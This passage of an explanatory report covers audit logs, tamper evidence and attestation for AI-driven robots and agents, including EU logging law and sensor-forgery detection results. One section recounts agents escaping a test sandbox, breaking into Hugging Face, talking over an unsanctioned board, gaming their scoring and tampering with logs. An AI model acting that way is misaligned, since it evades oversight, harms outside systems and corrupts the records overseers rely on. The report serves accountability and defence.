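|v₂ − v₁| ≤ 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 metres per second

A sudden drop from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second breaks this rule. The reading could be false, or the robot could have hit something. The logging program should therefore flag and keep such readings, because a seemingly impossible reading may be the best evidence of a collision.

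The Franka researchers tested four detectors based on how a real arm behaves. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed, first when the false readings were plain simulator output and then after the team made them imitate the small vibrations of a real arm.

| What the detector checked | Missed, plain simulation | Missed, realistic forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Values stay within their normal range | 97% | 98% |
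| Reported speed matches the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Joints vibrate together as in a real arm | 5% | 95% |
| Readings vary over time as in a real arm | 13% | 87% |

Three of the detectors caught most of the crude forgeries, so they would make an attack harder to prepare. But all four together would have flagged only 20% of the realistic ones, even if no two had caught the same attack. The team gives no false-alarm rates. It wrote the detectors itself, so a more specialised one might do better.

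A false alarm does little harm if the robot only marks it in the log, but a robot that stopped for false alarms ten times an hour would be of little use in a warehouse. The operator could set a low threshold for logging a disagreement and a higher one for stopping the robot, so that an investigator would still have a record of the smaller discrepancies.

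## Audit trails: what European law requires and what investigators have used

A record of conflicting sensor readings helps an investigator only if somebody keeps it and has to hand it over. Separate EU laws on machinery, AI and defective products affect whether that happens, and many of their rules take effect between December 2026 and August 2028. Suppose the warehouse robot's maker puts it on the EU market on 1 February 2027, and it injures a worker on 6 October 2027.

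### What the machine has to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Its annex of safety requirements includes several duties about records.

- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and provide this information at any time in an easily accessible form.
- It must collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration. A similar duty covers hardware that gives access to safety-critical software.
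- A log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the machine's sale must remain available for five years after each upload.
- If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying autonomy, it must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. These data must remain available for one year.

If a technician uploads new safety software to the robot on 1 March 2027, the log should show that version until at least 1 March 2032.

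The duty to collect evidence of interventions in the machine's software is the closest these rules come to requiring tamper evidence, but it does not mention the log. The annex also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical data against intentional corruption. An authority could argue that this data includes the log, but the annex doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or outside copies.

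It doesn't mention hardware attestation either. The robot could identify its software by showing a version number on a screen, and altered software could show the same number. A TPM quote would be much stronger evidence, but a manufacturer can apparently comply without one.

The one-year record may also omit the most important decision, the language model's choice of aisle, because the model probably isn't a safety system. The robot's obstacle check is one, so the record might show that the check detected the worker too late, but not why the robot was in that aisle. It is also debatable whether a language model has "self-evolving behaviour" if its weights stay the same after installation.

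### The AI Act's logs and the 2026 change for machines

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.

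Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs for at least six months, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, if the logs are under their control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

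These duties no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws for which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, not including Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation's annex, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, which include Article 12, and four other articles, one of which is Article 19. Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, is not among them, so unless the Commission goes further, the warehouse may have no equivalent duty to keep the robot's logs, even if it holds the most complete copy.

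The Omnibus did not change the Machinery Regulation's recording duties, so they still apply from January 2027. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, the Omnibus change is a reorganisation of the rules, and their effect on machines will depend on what the Commission writes.

The AI Act still applies directly to other high-risk systems, but later than planned.

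| Type of high-risk AI | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as evaluating workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related AI in certain other products, such as toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety-related AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

An agent that drove the robot and also rated the warehouse's workers could fall under two sets of rules.

An agent that only drives the robot may not be high-risk. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The firm running the agent could argue that the agent only chooses errands and that a separate obstacle check protects people. A regulator could reply that a faulty agent can send a heavy machine into a crowded aisle. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the obstacle check is known to miss people.

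### When an injured worker asks for the log

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product. An online service that a robot needs for one of its functions can count as a component, so the firm that runs the agent could be liable as well as the robot's maker.

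The directive doesn't require anyone to keep a log, but it gives an injured person a way to obtain one. If the worker presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a file of 15,000 control cycles.

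The worker normally has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But the court must presume a defect in any of the following situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against that kind of harm.
- The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If a worker still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or its causal link to the injury despite the disclosure, the court must also presume it if the worker shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

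These rules give a manufacturer a reason to keep good records. Suppose the robot's owner installed an altered navigator without the manufacturer's consent. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, as long as it did not come from software within the manufacturer's control. A record of the installation would be valuable evidence, especially if someone other than the manufacturer held a copy.

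The outcome is less clear when no log exists. A defendant can't disclose a record it never made, so the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply. The worker could argue that the missing log breaches the Machinery Regulation, but would still have to persuade the court that the logging rule protects against collisions. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult may help the worker more.

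The Machinery Regulation also requires the five-year and one-year records "exclusively" for showing an authority that the machine complies with the rules. A manufacturer might cite that word to refuse an injured worker's request for the records. The worker could answer that the Product Liability Directive covers any relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a court may have to settle the question.

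The directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers liable, so the warehouse will often not be a defendant under it. If the warehouse merely uses the robot and keeps the only full log, the worker may have to rely on other national rules to obtain it.

The retention periods also don't match the time allowed for a claim.

| Record or claim | Date |
|---|---|
| Required storage of safety-decision data from the collision ends | 6 October 2028 |
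| The worker's usual time limit ends, if the worker knew the relevant facts on the day | 6 October 2030 |
| Required log of the safety software uploaded on 1 March 2027 ends | 1 March 2032 |
| General ten-year limit on claims about this robot ends | 1 February 2037 |

The safety-decision data could disappear two years before the worker's time limit expires, so a worker who suspects a defect should immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve it.

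The next table compares what the three laws require.

| Law | Logs | Tamper evidence | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Required for interventions, safety software and, on some machines, safety decisions | Evidence of software changes, but no stated method for protecting the log | Not required |
| AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Not mentioned in Articles 12 or 26 | Not mentioned in Articles 12 or 26 |
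| Product Liability Directive | No duty to keep them, but courts can order disclosure | Not required | Not required |

Technical standards may be more specific. In September 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

### Which records settle which claim

A legal duty to keep logs does not establish which records would prove an operator's statement about its agent. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The statement "Our robot is safe" omits all four, so by this standard nobody can check it.

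The verdict on a claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. The table applies Zhao's six common claims to the warehouse.

| Operator's claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the documented one | Identifiers of the model, tools and controls in each run, matched to the documentation in force | Whether the documentation covers all the controls |
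| The log includes every drive | A comparison with a record that the agent doesn't write | Whether a command avoided every recorded route |
| A supervisor approved every drive | Prior permission, recorded by a separate server, for that destination and speed | What the supervisor understood |
| The agent follows the driving policy | The policy in force, applied to the records of drives and approvals | Compliance with vague rules, such as "drive considerately" |
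| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures, a checkpoint that another party holds, and an independent record of drives | Events that no independent record covers |
| Tests show that the guardrail works | The version tested, results for each data source and a comparison with a trivial method | Whether the results apply to this warehouse |

The comparison with a trivial method matters because a guardrail can get a respectable score just because the test contains many dangerous commands. Zhao's own benchmark, CatchBench, which tests methods for finding agents with excessive permissions, has a similar problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, a set of five rules scored 0.654, while flagging every agent without examining any scored 0.601.

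Current guidance leaves out some of this evidence. AIMS, an IETF working-group draft on identifying agents, requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include only the requested action, without details such as an email's recipient. Farley's receipt format has the same gap.

### Why a perfect signature can leave a claim undecidable

Zhao proves that some claims remain undecidable however well the operator protects its own log. Suppose an insurer reads only that log to check whether a supervisor approved every drive. Let R(W) be the records that a history W leaves behind, and compare two histories:

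R(W₁) = R(W₂)

In W₁, the robot made three drives, all approved and all logged. In W₂, it also made a fourth drive without approval, which the operator left out of the log. The claim is true only in W₁, but the insurer sees the same three entries in both cases. Neither "supported" nor "contradicted" would be correct in both, so the only reliable verdict is "undecidable".

Neither signing the entries nor depositing their hashes with an outside witness changes this, because the log never included the fourth drive. The insurer needs a separate record that would have captured it, such as receipts from a controller that the operator can't alter.

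Contradicting a claim is easier, because one authenticated drive with no matching permission is enough if the list of permissions is complete. If a server failure destroyed part of the list, the permission for that drive might have been lost, so the drive alone doesn't contradict the claim.

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case of an email agent. A mail server shows four external messages from the agent's account, but the agent's correctly signed log contains only three. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so its status is undecidable. A warehouse could have the same problem if its robot controller recorded four drives and its agent recorded three, because a technician with a handheld remote might have driven the robot the fourth time.

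The proof assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents them. This assumption is generous after an accident, when an operator might want to add a record of a cautious drive that never happened. The proof also assumes that the independent records are accurate, although the attack on the Franka arm showed that several apparently separate robot records can depend on the same false readings. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real audits.

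### Checking that the deployed agent is the documented one

The warehouse operator might claim, "Our robot runs the agent described in our documents." An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "For every drive in October 2027, the model, system prompt, tool definitions and speed-limit program matched the documentation in force at the time."

For drive i at time t(i), let M(i) be the measured configuration and D(t) the documented one. The auditor checks whether

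M(i) = D( t(i) )

Suppose the controller recorded 400 drives. If all 400 have valid quotes tied to their commands and all the configurations match, the records support the claim. If 396 match and a network failure destroyed the other four quotes, the auditor can confirm the 396 but cannot decide whether the claim holds for the whole month. If any authenticated drive used a different model, the records contradict the claim.

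Attestation helps here because a quote replaces the operator's own label for the model with a signed measurement. To support this claim, the quote has to cover the model's weights, the prompt and the controls, not just the program that loads them. The auditor also needs to know that the operator couldn't have extracted the attestation key.

Documentation may be a bigger obstacle than the hardware. Zhao points out that a draft documentation guide from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models but leaves complete AI systems for later. An operator could follow the guide without ever describing the speed-limit program. A quote would show which program ran, but the auditor would have no documented version to compare it with. The dated list of approved measurements therefore has to cover the whole configuration.

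### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

An investigation of AI agents shows how much outsiders may have to rely on the company under investigation. In a July 2026 incident that involved no robot, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, and gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of that outside review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report.

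The main records were transcripts of the agents' work and evidence from an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used to communicate. The reviewers spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises, so they depended on the company for access to internal records. Hugging Face had its own view of the attack and published a technical timeline, according to noze's company blog post *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

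OpenAI also set the boundaries of the incident, defining the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) post about the findings. The web version by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer range, 26 June to 13 July, so the review included some earlier events. Both ranges exclude any related activity after 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it. Their statement is useful because they saw more than the public did. But outside readers can't check whether OpenAI supplied every relevant transcript, or whether anyone altered the records before the review. In six days, the reviewers could hardly have read everything that 1,200 agents wrote.

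Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to make the test's scoring program accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, a secondary source, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Even a small share of false transcripts could mislead someone who sampled only a few.

### What attestation would have changed

Attestation could have helped identify the models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models took part, but an internal research model primarily drove the incident. The reviewers could have checked this if a TEE had tied each transcript to a measurement of the model that wrote it. OpenAI would have had to give them the expected measurement because the internal model wasn't public.

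A separate, attested logging program could also have made tampering harder by signing each entry with a key the agents could not access. An agent that edited the log files could not then have produced valid signatures for the altered entries. If METR had received a hash of the log every hour in July, it could have checked the August transcripts against those hashes and detected changes made by the agents or OpenAI after each hash was sent.

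An attested logger would still have left other gaps, because it records only the channels connected to it and these agents had found an unauthorised one. OpenAI writes that they also exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. An attestation quote might have shown the expected software throughout such an attack, and a spoofed transcript could still have had a valid signature.

The agreement the reviewers worked under would have had to set the period under review, prevent redactions and allow more than six days, because attestation could not do any of these. A warehouse owner could write into its contract in advance who may inspect the robot's records after an injury, how soon, and how far back.

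Hugging Face's records would have been useful even without attestation because a different company kept them. If OpenAI's transcripts had shown one intrusion and Hugging Face's server logs had shown two, the reviewers would have known to look for missing records. A warehouse landlord's door or camera system might provide a similar independent record for a robot.

### Personal data and how long to keep it

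A more detailed robot log reveals more about people who work nearby. Camera images can show who was in an aisle, and a series of them can show how often someone took a break. A home robot's log can include conversations and pictures of children. Somebody has to store the original data even if the ledger holds only hashes of it.

Where the AI Act applies directly, Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. It also requires deployers to use the provider's information in a data protection assessment where privacy law calls for one. Warehouses should do the same for a robot under the Machinery Regulation, even if the Commission doesn't copy Article 26. Otherwise, workers may reasonably suspect that the safety log is there to monitor them.

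Storage is another reason not to keep everything. At the TurtleBot3's rate of 1.4 megabytes a second, a robot that works eight hours a day would produce about 40 gigabytes of data daily, or 10 terabytes over 250 working days. Signed receipts for 20 velocity commands a second would take about 67 gigabytes over the same period, using Figuera's size of 467 bytes each.

A sensible arrangement would keep the receipts for the full ten years and delete most camera images after a few weeks. If a bump sensor triggers or a worker reports an injury, the system could keep the images from the five minutes before and after, which would take about 840 megabytes. Routine deletion has to wait long enough for people to report injuries they don't notice at once.

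An operator could still use routine deletion to hide an accident. The deletion program should add a signed entry for each deletion, with the date range and the rule it applied. If the rule was to delete images after 30 days and the program deleted them after two, the investigator would have reason to ask why. Zhao recommends that independent records contain only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on access and retention. For a ceiling camera, that might mean storing the robot's position and discarding the workers' faces.

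### Keys that have to outlast the robot

The controller's private signing key should have a short life, because anyone who copies it can sign false records. The controller could replace the key every month and destroy the old one. Investigators can still check old receipts if somebody has kept the matching public keys and their certificates.

A decryption key has to be kept as long as the encrypted records. As with Sello's receipts, the only holder shouldn't be a possible suspect, but giving the manufacturer a copy would let another company see what happens in the warehouse. One solution is to split the key among the operator, the manufacturer and the insurer, so that any two can open the records but none can alone. This works less well if two of them would both benefit from hiding a fault.

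Ten years is long enough for a robot maker to go out of business or a chip maker to stop supporting an old processor. The archive should therefore include everything needed to check an attestation quote: the certificates, the list of revoked keys from when the quote was made, the approved measurements and the checking software. Someone should test the archive every year by decrypting and verifying a few old records.

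### The danger of trusting a green tick

An agent's account can be false or incomplete even when every receipt passes verification, and a busy investigator may overlook this. Zhao describes an experiment in which Dai and colleagues (2026) introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

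The zero is expected, given the design of a hash chain. The result for the outside log is more useful, although 28 cases are too few to show that the log would catch every error. That result also supports spending money on a second source of records before adding more signatures to the first.

Verification programs could reduce the confusion by reporting each result separately. For the October collision, the report might read: "212 signatures valid; two drives in the controller's record missing from the agent's log; no independent record of the robot's position." The warehouse's operators would then know that they need a ceiling camera more than a stronger signature. Zhao similarly advises auditors to name the missing record whenever they return an undecidable verdict.
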